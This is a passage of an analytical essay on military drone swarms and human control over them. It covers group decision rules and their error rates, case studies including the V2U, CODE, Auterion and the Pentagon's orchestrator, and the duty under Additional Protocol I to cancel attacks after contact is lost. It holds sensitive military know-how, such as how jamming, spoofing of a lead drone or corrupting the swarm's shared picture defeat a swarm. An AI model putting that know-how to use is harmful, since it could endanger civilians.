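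People make most of their decisions before launch, when they choose the rules and limits. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that when the US Air Force began testing Perdix, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. This was impossible because the drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to ask instead for "a box", an area the drones would stay inside.

Verbruggen lists four ways to steer a group after launch. The operator can switch it to another pre-programmed behaviour, adjust a setting such as the distance between drones, take control of one drone and let the others respond to it, or add imaginary objects that attract or repel the drones. She stresses that most of these work indirectly. Only the individual drones physically exist, so the operator can't give an order to the swarm itself and has to predict how changes to the drones will alter the group's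 behaviour.

This is difficult because of emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interactions between members without being programmed into any of them. Suppose each drone in a search follows two sensible rules: circle anything that might be of interest, and if two neighbours are circling, go and help them. If two drones happen to circle the same broken-down tractor, a third will join them, then others that notice the first three. Eventually the whole group may leave the rest of the area unsearched, even though neither rule includes an instruction to abandon the search.

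Engineers can check that every drone follows its rules and still not know what the group will do. According to Verbruggen, they typically get the group behaviour they want by running long series of experiments, changing the rules slightly each time. They also build some randomness into each drone so that the drones do not all take the same action at once, but the randomness makes errors harder to reproduce. Some researchers she cites doubt that an operator could reliably call off a mission if such a group began to act dangerously.

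Some experts cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that emergent behaviour is unpredictable in principle, while others think that engineers can predict simple patterns but not the details. Those details may be what matters to a commander. Confining the drones to a box can guarantee where they will be, but if they choose their own targets, it does not guarantee which vehicle inside the box they will attack.

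Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also ranked the methods and found that no single one was best at everything. Like Verbruggen, they generally judged the decentralised methods more resilient but less predictable than central planning. They made a partial exception for groups in which each drone carries a library of pre-programmed behaviours, and cited CODE as an example. Such a group is resilient and fairly predictable until it meets a situation that the library does not cover. These rankings are the two analysts' judgement, informed by interviews and published research rather than by measurements of their own.

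Scharre expects a central planner to reach a workable plan sooner, whereas Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect a decentralised group to respond to a command sooner. These claims are compatible because they concern different stages. A decentralised group receives a command directly, without a planner to translate it, but may then need several rounds of negotiation to work out who does what.

### Three composition rules

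A group can use any of these methods to choose search areas, where a mistake wastes time. But when it decides whether a vehicle is a legitimate target, it matters how many drones have to agree. Burak Oktenli set out three patterns in his Lieber Institute article of July 2026. In the first, a small group attacks only when each member's own targeting threshold is met. In the second, a large operation succeeds when enough of its members reach their targets, whatever happens to the others. In the third, one lead drone coordinates and the rest follow.

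He finds all three patterns in the war in Ukraine. He places small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war close to the first, sees Ukraine's more recent use of coordinated drones as moving towards the second, and assigns Russian long-range strike packages to the third. He takes the facts from work by research institutes, but matching forces to patterns is his own interpretation, which he words cautiously.

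In his first example, Oktenli says responsibility is easy to trace because people in those early teams confirmed each attack and left a record. But the rule does not require human confirmation. Five drones running on software could apply it without anyone confirming the attack. An inquiry into who was responsible would then have a record of five sensor readings above a threshold instead of five human decisions.

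The second pattern measures how many drones arrive and does not cover identification, so an operation could easily meet the standard while some drones attacked the wrong vehicles. A majority vote on what a vehicle is would be a separate rule, which designers could add to any of the three patterns.

Oktenli argues that engineers and commanders fix the composition rule long before the drones fly. This is true of a simple system, but Scharre thought the best swarm would change its method in flight, using radio capacity when it was available and falling back on decentralised decisions when it was not. Designers would still have written the conditions for switching in advance, but which rule applied to a particular attack might depend on how well the enemy's jammers were working at the time.

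### How often the group is wrong

Suppose that five drones observe the same civilian vehicle, each with an illustrative 10 per cent chance of wrongly identifying it as military. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one drone's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If each of five drones is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the group's error rate depends on its decision rule. When one report is enough for the group to attack, the group avoids a mistake only if all five drones are right, so the chance of error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Under a majority rule, the group errs only if at least three drones are wrong at once. The chance of that is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 per cent. If all five must agree, the chance of error is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. A group that follows a leader is wrong whenever the leader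 is, which is 10 per cent of the time.

These differences make careful wording important. A rule that "each member must meet its own threshold" could mean that nobody attacks until all five drones agree, or that each drone may attack as soon as it meets its own threshold. Under the second reading, one report is enough for an attack, and the group would make a mistake about 40,000 times as often as under the first.

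Requiring all five drones to agree also makes the group miss more real targets. If each drone recognises a real missile launcher 90 per cent of the time, all five will do so in only 59 per cent of cases, whereas a majority will in about 99 per cent. An officer whose own troops are within range of that launcher would have a strong reason to prefer the majority rule. But that rule's 0.9 per cent risk of a wrong identification applies to each civilian vehicle. On a road with a hundred of them, all equally likely to confuse the drones, the chance of at least one wrong identification is about 58 per cent.

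The protection also shrinks as the group loses members. If every drone still in contact must agree, a group reduced to two errs in 1 per cent of cases, a thousand times as often as a group of five. A single remaining drone errs in 10 per cent. The designers could always require five confirmations, but then the first loss would stop the group from attacking, which would defeat much of the purpose of building a group that can tolerate losses.

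### When all the drones make the same mistake

These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the drones' errors are independent, which is hard to defend. Drones that run the same recognition software will tend to misidentify the same objects, such as an agricultural machine with a long pipe on top. The table keeps each drone's error rate at 10 per cent and changes only how much the errors overlap. In the middle column, a shared cause makes all five drones err at once in 5 per cent of cases, and the rest of their errors are independent.

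| How the group decides | Independent errors | Half of each drone's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report is enough | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| A leader decides | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

When half the errors are shared, requiring all five drones to agree is hardly better than requiring three, and both rules fail in about one case in twenty. When all the errors are shared, the choice of rule makes no difference, because all five drones are wrong in the same cases. Even if only a tenth of each drone's errors are shared, requiring all five to agree still fails about 1 per cent of the time, a thousand times the rate for independent errors.

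Testing one drone repeatedly would establish its 10 per cent error rate but not which column applies. To find that out, testers would have to record how all five drones classify the same vehicles under the same conditions. Viewing the vehicles from different angles, or using recognition software from different developers, would presumably reduce the overlap in the drones' mistakes, though software from two developers might still make similar mistakes if it was trained on similar pictures.

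Sharing information can create the same problem even when the drones would have judged differently on their own. If the others treat the first drone's report as established, their agreement adds no evidence. Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026) describes a system from the state corporation Rostec in which the first drone to detect a target sends the information to the rest, which then strike simultaneously. As described, one report is enough to trigger the strike. This is a manufacturer's claim relayed by Russian state media, and it leaves out whether the other drones, or the single operator said to control up to ten of them, check the first drone's identification.

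An enemy can also cause shared errors deliberately. Oktenli notes that in his third pattern, every follower inherits the error if the leader is misled. An order of succession does not help, because it replaces the leader only when it goes silent, and a deceived leader keeps transmitting normally.

Oktenli also considers an enemy who corrupts the group's shared picture over several weeks. The drones' records would still agree with one another, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong. He considers this plausible in Ukraine, where each side has had a long time to learn how to deceive the other's sensors, but he does not report a case. The possibility qualifies Scharre's argument that nobody can hijack a decentralised swarm as a whole, because drones without a leader still share a weakness if they all rely on the same picture. A commander who approves an attack based on that picture is no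 more able than the drones to notice that it is false.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U attack drones may coordinate by sight. According to the *Economist* article, the colour of a drone's wings marks its place in the order of attack, with red first, for example, and orange second. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead "risks jumping the queue" and taking its followers with it.

The article does not explain why this would happen, but the most likely reason is that the software cannot distinguish between a predecessor that has gone and one that is hidden by smoke or has turned out of view. The orange drone would then attack as if it were first in line, and the drones behind, which take their places from it, would move up too. The attack would depart from its commander's plan even though every drone had followed its rule correctly. The article presents this as a risk and reports no instance of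 it.

The public evidence on the V2U consists of recovered parts and sightings, and many of the sightings come from one man, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio. Ukraine's defence intelligence agency examined the parts, and Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes it as saying that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) notes that the agency did not address whether the drones work together.

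Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* reports that several detections of V2Us in groups of two to six suggested to Beskrestnov that the drones carry some kind of swarm software. He also thought that Russia was probably still testing the drones.

The most detailed sighting was in the village of Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region, on 24 May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle above the village before diving towards vehicles and people near a market. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that one of the seven had colourful markings on its wings. Beskrestnov says the markings let the drones recognise one another. Markings on only one drone could hardly have put all seven in order, though the others may have had markings that nobody recorded.

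A circle of drones is also weak evidence of coordination, because seven drones that had stored the same route and waiting point would arrive together and circle without reacting to one another. The *Economist* article describes one drone taking over another's target, which would prove coordination if accurate, but the article does not identify its source.

Accounts of the V2U's radio equipment are also hard to reconcile. Long War Journal presumes that the drones could communicate through the mobile-network or Wi-Fi devices on board. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found none of the communication components an operator would need to control the drone. Both could be right if the radios served some other purpose or if Russia built several versions. CSIS concludes that the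 V2U is "likely" fully autonomous and says Russia has continued to deploy it despite civilian casualties.

Beskrestnov thought the drones at Velykyi Burluk had detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot, and people at the market, and had decided to attack them. If he is right, seven copies of the same software may have misidentified the same parked cars. But the software may instead have been set to attack any vehicles it found, or someone may have chosen the village centre as the target before launch. A list of recovered parts is not enough to establish which explanation is correct, though a flight log might be if it recorded how each drone classified the cars and whether any drone changed course because of another.

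## What the human commander decides

An order to send drones can cover a single vehicle or an entire valley, and the commander who gives it may know a great deal or very little about what the drones will hit. Even a complete flight log from Velykyi Burluk would not include the order that sent the drones there.

### Five things a person can approve

Suppose a commander sends six drones against mobile missile launchers in a valley that also contains a village and several farms. The table lists five orders the commander could give or approve, from most to least specific.

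| What the person approves | What the person knows at that moment | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack: "hit this vehicle now" | Where the vehicle is, how it looks on the screen and, if the picture is good enough, who is near it | How to fly there and keep track of the vehicle |
| A list of targets: "hit these four launchers" | Which objects are on the list and why, but not what has happened around them since | Which drone attacks which launcher, in what order, and whether the object it finds is the one on the list |
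| A group plan: "three drones search the north while three wait to follow up" | Which drones will do what, and any targets that the plan names | How to carry out each step and, if the plan allows attacks on whatever the drones find, what to attack |
| A type of target within an area and time: "any launcher in this valley before 16:00" | The description, the boundaries and roughly how many civilians are likely to be inside them | Whether a particular object fits the description, and when to attack it |
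| Only an aim: "stop the enemy launching missiles from this valley" | The result that the commander wants and any limits in standing orders | What to attack, where, when and how |

The person who gives a more specific order is not always better informed. An officer who approves each attack from a blurred picture, with four seconds to decide, may know less about the target than one who approved a list after analysts had watched the launchers for two days. But a list goes out of date. A launcher that stood alone at dawn may have a bus beside it by noon, and the officer who approved the list will not know unless somebody looks again.

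A group plan is hard to classify because it describes a division of labour and does not always name targets. Approving a plan that names every target is much like approving a list, but approving one that names none and lets the drones attack what they find is closer to approving a type of target. An outsider who knows only that a commander approved the plan therefore knows very little about what the commander decided.

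Who suggests the target also matters. A commander can pick out a vehicle and assign it to the drones, or the drones can propose a vehicle for the commander to accept or reject. When the drones propose, the commander may see only a close-up of the vehicle, without the surroundings, such as a farmyard, that would help identify it.

One mission can combine several of these approvals. The commander in the valley could give the drones only a goal for the search and still insist on approving each attack. Anyone who claims that a person controls a swarm should therefore say which of its actions the person controls.

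### CODE's interface

In DARPA's 2015 description of CODE, the aircraft would recommend actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or direct the aircraft to collect more data. The last option is valuable when the supervisor is unsure about a vehicle. Another aircraft can look at it from a different side before the supervisor decides whether to attack, though the vehicle may drive away in the meantime.

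In the prototype interface that DARPA described in 2016, the commander can start a task by circling some of the aircraft on the display and saying "This is Group 1", then circling part of the map and saying "Group 1 search this area." The software makes those aircraft a sub-team, divides the search among them, and reassigns their previous tasks to the other aircraft.

This redistribution can change tasks that the commander did not mention. Suppose the commander assigns three of eight aircraft to a search, and one of the three was already on its way to attack a radar with the commander's approval. The software passes the attack to one of the other five, which will arrive ten minutes later and from the opposite direction, over a village.

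DARPA's researchers evidently considered such side effects, because they worked on how the interface should display a new plan along with its potential impact on other mission objectives. Commanders could also see alternative courses of action and change what the aircraft were doing in real time. DARPA's announcement gives no results from trials with commanders that would help to show whether a busy commander would notice that the attack on the radar now crossed the village.

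Depending on what DARPA calls pre-set mission rules, the software either displays the new plan and waits for the commander's approval or carries it out directly. The commander says the same words in both cases. But with direct execution, the commander has approved only the request for a search, and by the time the display shows that the radar has been reassigned to another aircraft, that aircraft may already be turning towards it.

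Whoever sets these rules therefore decides which later decisions a person will make. DARPA did not say who that would be, whether the commander could change the rules during a mission, or whether one mission could have different rules for different actions. Separate rules would make sense because a commander might let the software rearrange a search but insist on approving any change to an attack. With a single setting, the commander would have to approve every small change of route or give up approving changes to attacks.

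DARPA's worked example covers only a search. For attacks, DARPA said in both announcements that the aircraft would engage targets under established rules of engagement, which may or may not require a person to approve each attack. The same software could therefore have supported either close or very loose human control, depending on its users' orders and settings. In the 2015 description, a supervisor answers each recommendation, while in the 2016 description the software may act directly. The two descriptions may refer to different settings, or DARPA may have changed what it wanted.

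DARPA also wanted CODE aircraft to recruit others from nearby friendly forces. A recruited aircraft would presumably arrive with orders from its own commander. If it then attacked something under the new group's plan, one commander would have approved its presence in the area and another would have approved the plan, but it is unclear whether either would have approved the attack.

### Plays

Ledé told DARPA that CODE's users could easily create new tactics because "the concept for CODE is play-based tactics". He did not explain the term, but it presumably comes from team sports, where a play is a rehearsed set of moves that a captain can call by name. The players know their parts and adapt them to their opponents' positions. "Group 1 search this area" would work as a play because the commander names the action, the participants and the place, and the software works out the details.

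Plays shorten orders by moving most of the decisions into the definition of the play. In a hypothetical play called "search and report", each aircraft would send back a picture of anything it found, and a person would still have to approve any attack. In another called "search and strike", the nearest armed aircraft would attack what was found. A commander could switch from the first to the second by changing one word, and would then have approved attacks on a type of target within an area, perhaps without knowing exactly how the play's author had defined that type.

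New plays are easy to write, which makes it harder for a commander to know what an order permits. A commander who practised "search and strike" in spring may call it in autumn, after someone has changed how confident the software must be before it attacks. The order would sound the same, so a commander unaware of the change would not know what it now permitted.

### Ukrainian systems

The operator chooses the targets in Pasika, a system made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering. According to the *Economist* article in The Straits Times, the drones navigate on their own to a predefined area and orbit there, communicating by radio, until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard says Pasika has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too rapid to stop with individual drones.

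Much of that speed probably comes from having several drones already waiting nearby, so people may not be spending less time choosing targets. The article does not say whether the operator releases the drones one at a time or assigns several targets at once. An operator using Pasika could therefore be approving each attack or a short list of targets.

In Swarmer's team of one scout and two bombers, a single identification by the operator may lead to two attacks. The article does not say whether the operator can still stop the second bomber after the first has struck. This matters a great deal if the first bomb disables a vehicle and the crew climb out with their hands up. The company also claims to have tested swarms of up to 25 drones. If a single identification led all of them to attack, the operator would approve far more force with the same act.

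### Auterion's two demonstrations

In January 2026 one operator used three armed drones to destroy three targets at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. Auterion (2026), whose software coordinated the drones, said that the operator assigned objectives and authorised "lethal effects". The software handled navigation and formation, kept the drones out of one another's way and guided them to their targets. Janes dates the test to 13 January, the date on the company's announcement, and Breaking Defense dates it to 8 January, but they are almost certainly describing the same test.

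Accounts of the operator's role in the test are harder to reconcile. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes a Pentagon video of the test, in which a fourth drone led the three that attacked. The narrator said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, likened the operator to a mission commander who gave the group general orders.

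If the operator designated three particular tanks, he or she approved a list of targets. If the leader drone identified them after a general order, the operator may have approved only a type of target, or an aim. Both accounts could be true if the leader drone found the tanks with its camera and the operator then selected them from the picture. The narrator may also have been describing what the Pentagon hopes such a group will do in future. The distinction had little practical effect in this test, because the targets were inflatable tanks on a military range and there was presumably nothing else to hit.

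Bloomberg reported on another Auterion demonstration in August 2026, this time on a farm in Maryland. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian-language account of that report, the operator enlarged the picture from the leader drone's camera and selected five patches of pixels on a Cold War tank, one for each drone. He lifted a red safety cover and pressed a single button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, then flew 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another.

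This was about as specific as an approval can be, since the operator chose the tank and which part of it each drone would hit. The software only had to keep following a patch of an image, even if the tank moved, and did not have to recognise a tank. RTVI's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of the same report, also describes the operator assigning each drone its own part of the target.

At an assumed 20 metres per second, the flight after the button press would have taken ten seconds, long enough for someone to walk out from behind the tank. InternetUA compares the drones in this phase to unstoppable missiles but does not say whether the operator could have called them off.

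Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that drones with his company's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of strikes used automatic target recognition. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he could not comment. Meier also says that, for now, a human commander always checks a target that the software has found and selected before allowing the strike. If both statements are accurate, "autonomous" mostly describes how the drones flew, not whether a person checked the target. He adds that the technology could already carry out the whole process without a person, and that whether to use it that way is a political decision.

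### Atlas

Chinese state media make a much larger claim for a system called Atlas. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, one command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, launched from two vehicles carrying 48 each. The state broadcaster CCTV compared this to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. All the information about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and affiliated experts, and SlashGear notes that nobody has independently verified it.

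The figure of 96 does not show what the person approves. The part of the broadcast about three similar-looking targets is more informative. Atlas allegedly identified the command vehicle among them by itself, launched drones and hit it. On that account, someone gave the system a description of the target, or perhaps only a goal, and the software chose which one to hit.

SlashGear does not mention whether anyone confirmed the choice before the launch. If a person saw the three vehicles on a screen and agreed with the software, that person approved an individual target, and the broadcast left out this undramatic step. A state that wants to impress foreign rivals has some reason to omit it, just as an American company selling to a cautious customer has a reason to emphasise its human operator.

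### The Pentagon's mixed-fleet software

The Pentagon wants one person to direct different kinds of vehicles, including aircraft, boats and ground robots. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, launched a contest worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) describes this as software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions machines can carry out.

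Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said that people should be able to use the orchestrator "the way they already command", by stating in plain language the effects, constraints, timing and priorities they want. He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

These two goals can conflict, because plain language leaves a lot unstated. Breaking Defense quotes some of the commands that the software should understand. One, "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", specifies a formation and leaves little room for misunderstanding. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It does not define a threat or say whether the vehicles should report it, retreat or attack if one crosses the line.

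A human subordinate could ask the commander to clarify an order. The orchestrator could too, but Breaking Defense reports that part of the challenge is for it to adapt its plan to new information without asking for new instructions. The software could display its interpretation before acting, much as CODE did when its mission rules required it to wait. The commander would then be approving the software's version of the order, including its definition of a threat. The contest's guidance to companies requires realistic displays of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control", which matters especially when the link is unreliable.

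On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the orchestrator. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the announcement, in which Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works on the Pentagon's uncrewed systems, said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". This phrase would fit any of the five kinds of approval, whether the operator chooses each target or states an aim once a day.

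ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. Those criteria are reasonable, but software could meet both and still regularly misinterpret orders. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon will publish the results when the contest ends. The most useful result here would be how often the vehicles did something the operator had not intended.

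### Does approving a plan approve every attack in it?

If one person is to command dozens of drones, that person may not have time to approve every attack. It is tempting to say that this does not matter, because the person has already approved them all together. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The commander approved the group's plan.
2. Every attack that the group made was part of that plan.
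3. Anyone who approves a plan approves every part of it.
4. So the commander approved every attack.

The argument works well for a plan that names its targets. If the commander approves a plan that lists four launchers and the drones attack those four, it would be strange for the commander to say afterwards that any of those attacks was unapproved.

Premise 2 is doubtful when the plan does not name the targets. A plan to search the valley and attack any launcher there does not specify a particular attack when the commander approves it. The premise can also fail after the drones replan. If the mission rules allow direct execution of the new plan, the commander may have approved an earlier plan and never seen the one the drones followed when they attacked.

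A defender can respond that the plan included these attacks implicitly, because it covered any launcher in the valley. That works for launchers, but it causes trouble if the software mistakes a tractor for a launcher and a drone attacks it. If the commander approved attacks on launchers, nobody approved this one. If the commander approved attacks on anything the software classified as a launcher, the approval did cover the tractor. But that is much riskier to approve, and to do so responsibly the commander would need a good idea of how often the software is wrong.

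Drones made such a mistake in June 2026 during Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's programme of swarm trials, according to InternetUA. They had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian vehicles outside the designated operating area. Human commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they had learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

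An order to attack military vehicles in the operating area would have excluded those pickups by both type and location, yet the drones proposed them. This is decent evidence that drones can propose bad targets even under a sensible plan, and that a person who checks individual targets can catch some of the errors. But it is one incident described by an unnamed official, and InternetUA does not report how many proposals the commanders saw or whether they accepted any bad ones. Some other safeguard might also have stopped the drones from leaving the area.

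The official described people in these trials as "on the loop" because the drones can find and attack a target autonomously while a commander confirms the choice. It is unclear from this description whether the drones had to wait for the confirmation. If they did, a distracted commander would have done no harm; otherwise, the pickups may have been safe only because the commanders objected in time.

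Approving attacks one by one reduces the risk of error only if the commander gets new, current information about each target. If a plan contains 20 attacks, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being against the right target, the chance that at least one is against the wrong target is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Approving all 20 separately on the same information would add work but leave that risk unchanged.

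The most natural reply is that commanders have long approved attacks in general terms. An artillery officer can order a barrage on a wood without knowing where each shell will land, and a general can order a brigade to take a town without choosing its targets. Donovan appeals to the same tradition in the remark about how people "already command". Oktenli's view that a swarm's commander has the same legal duties as one who orders an artillery strike also fits this tradition, but it does not follow that approving a plan is enough to fulfil those duties.

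Both precedents are weaker than they look. The officer who orders a barrage chooses the ground, and the shells fall on or near it whatever is there, but the officer can at least ask beforehand who is likely to be in the wood. The brigade's soldiers do choose targets, but they are people who can see that the supposed launcher is a tractor, and they have legal duties of their own. A group of drones searching a valley also chooses targets, but it has no legal duties.

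Homing weapons are a better precedent. When a crew fires a salvo of Brimstone missiles at a column of vehicles, the missiles' software determines which vehicle each one attacks, and armed forces have accepted this for about twenty years. It would be hard to argue that nobody approved the attack on any one vehicle just because no one had singled it out. But the crew knows the column is there, and the missiles search a limited area and arrive soon after launch.

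An order to a swarm can relax all of these conditions. "Attack any launcher on this stretch of road in the next two minutes" is close to the Brimstone case, and a commander who gives that order can reasonably be said to have approved whatever launchers the drones hit. "Attack any launcher in this valley before dark" has the same form, but by dark the commander may have no idea what is in the valley, and will have approved mainly a method of choosing targets. Approving that method is still a real decision, and someone may have to answer for it, but it is not a decision about each attack.

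## What an order covers once contact is lost

When CODE's aircraft lost contact, they "retained mission plan intent", in DARPA's words, and carried on. DARPA said earlier drones had instead reverted to their last programmed mission.

This change makes the order the commander gave before the link failed much more important. A commander still in contact can correct a vague order or withdraw an outdated one. Once contact is lost, the drones have only the order, their settings and their sensor data to act on.

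### What a group can do without its commander

The older behaviour was not always more cautious, because a drone's last programmed mission could be a route home or an attack on a fixed target. The table lists four alternatives for the six drones hunting missile launchers in a valley with a village in it.

| After losing contact, the group | Cost in military effect | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|
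| Returns to base | A jammer is enough to end the attack | Very little, since the drones attack nothing |
| Loiters until the link comes back | The drones burn fuel and may be shot down while the launchers drive away | Little, unless the software attacks when fuel runs low |
| Continues, but only against targets a person has approved | Any launcher that was not on the list escapes | Nobody can withdraw the approval if the surroundings change |
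| Continues against new targets that fit the order | The smallest of the four | The software decides what fits, and nobody can correct it |

Designers can also combine these, for instance by having the group wait ten minutes and then go home.

If drones go home when they lose contact, the enemy can stop an attack by jamming them, without shooting any down. The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use* reports a claim by Auterion's Lorenz Meier that drones with his company's technology hit their targets every time in their first deployments in Ukraine, whereas manually controlled drones that lost their pilots to jamming did so 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Meier sells the product, and he did not expect a perfect record to last. But an army would probably want the technology even if the real gap were half that size.

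Meier's figures are a weak argument for attacking new targets, though, because a group of drones can work together and survive a good deal of jamming without choosing any targets of its own. In The Decoder's example, the drones carry on after jamming towards a tank that someone has already marked. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* quotes an officer whose unit has used Swarmer's software more than 100 times: "You set the target and they do the rest." The drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when.

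### The argument for continuing

The case for letting the group find and attack new targets without its commander runs roughly as follows:

1. The commander authorised the mission.
2. The group stays within the bounds that the commander set.
3. The commander's authority extends to every attack within those bounds.
4. So it extends to the attacks that the group makes after losing contact.

Premise 2 may not hold for a pop-up target. Suppose a fifth launcher drives out of a barn ten minutes after the link fails. The argument still holds if the order covered any launcher in the valley before 16:00 and the object really is a launcher. If the order listed four launchers, it does not cover the fifth.

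Perhaps the commander would have wanted the fifth one destroyed too, but that test does not limit what the order covers, since almost any attack on the enemy could pass it. DARPA's phrase "mission plan intent" is vague here because it could refer to the plan's limits or its purpose.

The argument is harder to defend when civilians join a convoy. At 14:00 the commander orders an attack on four ammunition lorries on the valley road, and at 14:10 the link fails. At 14:20 two buses carrying eighty villagers fleeing the fighting join the convoy. The same lorries are on the same road, so the group is still within its bounds on a literal reading. But the commander weighed the harm from attacking only the lorries, so premise 3 now looks false.

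A defender can rescue premise 3 by saying that every lawful order carries an unspoken condition, "unless this would cause excessive civilian harm". But premise 2 is then false, because it requires the group to notice when the condition applies, and software that looks only for lorries will not.

A ceasefire that begins while the group is out of contact undermines premise 1. If the two sides stop fighting at 14:30 and the commander tries to recall the drones but cannot reach them, they will continue to carry out a mission that the commander authorised but has since withdrawn.

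Surrender is slightly different because it is sometimes visible. A drone could in principle see a launcher's crew waving a white cloth, but it could not see their general surrender for them by radio. The law forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, regardless of the drones' original order.

The argument is therefore strongest just after the link fails, when the facts behind the order are probably still true, and it weakens the longer the group operates without contact.

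### The duty to cancel an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers cases where the facts change after an order is given. Under Article 57(2)(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Red Cross's restatement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, contains a very similar duty and requires each side to do "everything feasible" to fulfil it.

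This rule applies to the convoy with the buses but not to the ceasefire, because an ammunition lorry is still a military object after the fighting stops. The reasons to call off the attack in that case are the ceasefire itself and the commander's recall.

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel the attack or to whom the problem must become apparent. The commander and the operator are the obvious candidates while the link works, but lawyers can read the duty in several ways once contact is lost.

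On the most permissive reading, the duty ends when contact is lost, because a problem that nobody can see has not become apparent, and gunners have never been able to call back a shell. The commander would have to verify the targets and estimate the harm before launch. The legal scholar Tim McFarland, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, makes the related but more general point that no rule of humanitarian law seems to rule out "a degree of reliance on machines". The permissive reading fits the text and is hard to object to for a missile that flies for one minute. But for a group of drones that searches a valley for two hours, it would reward a commander for arranging not to learn of problems after launch.

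Others want people to keep the ability to intervene. According to a JURIST article by Elliot Winter, the chair of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons used an April 2026 summary to call on states to ensure they can deactivate these weapons in a timely manner. Winter goes further and thinks the safest option is to keep the weapon under an operator's direct control throughout. Both are proposals for what states should do, and neither is a settled reading of Article 57.

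Small differences in wording change what such proposals would allow a jammed swarm to do. Winter cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund, who found wordings that range from an ability to cancel, suspend or modify attacks to the possibility of intervening "at any point in time". The "any point" wording would forbid any attack after the link fails. A requirement for *timely* intervention might allow an attack if it came so soon after the order that little could have changed, or if the swarm had to regain contact before attacking.

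A third approach is to have the software cancel the attack. A drone could compare the scene with the picture that the commander approved and hold back if anything new had appeared near the target. It would not need to judge whether civilian harm was excessive, which is difficult even for people. This check would probably have saved the buses. But it would also let the enemy protect a launcher by parking a bus beside it, and it would not work for a pop-up target, because nobody has approved a picture of one.

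The customary rule requires a commander to do everything feasible. A commander who sent drones on a two-hour search without contact could hardly claim to have done so if a shorter search, or a setting that made the drones wait for the link, would have been enough.

A group has an advantage over a single drone because any one of the six that is still in contact with the commander can pass on an order to stop. Designers must decide whether one drone's report is enough to stop all of them. If a majority must receive the order directly, it will fail when only one drone has a link. If a single report is enough, an enemy who can forge one can stop the whole group.

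### The comparison with mission command

Armed forces already let people fight without contact with their commanders. In mission command, a superior sets an aim and some limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. A patrol whose radio breaks can go on fighting, and its attacks are still considered authorised. This raises the question of why drones that have "retained" their commander's intent should be any different.

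The main difference between a soldier and software is what each retains of an order. An officer might send a lieutenant to blow up a bridge so that enemy tanks cannot cross. The lieutenant arrives to find that the tanks crossed an hour ago and that refugees are now using the bridge. The lieutenant knows what the demolition was for, and so leaves the bridge standing. Software that has stored the bridge as its target will attack unless someone foresaw this situation and wrote a condition for it.

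The lieutenant can also ask a refugee what has happened, take prisoners, or refuse a plainly criminal order. From what DARPA described, CODE's aircraft could adapt how they carried out the mission but did not assess whether it still made sense. Newer software that interprets plain language may narrow this gap, but to show that it had, developers would have to test it in situations where the right response was to abandon the order.

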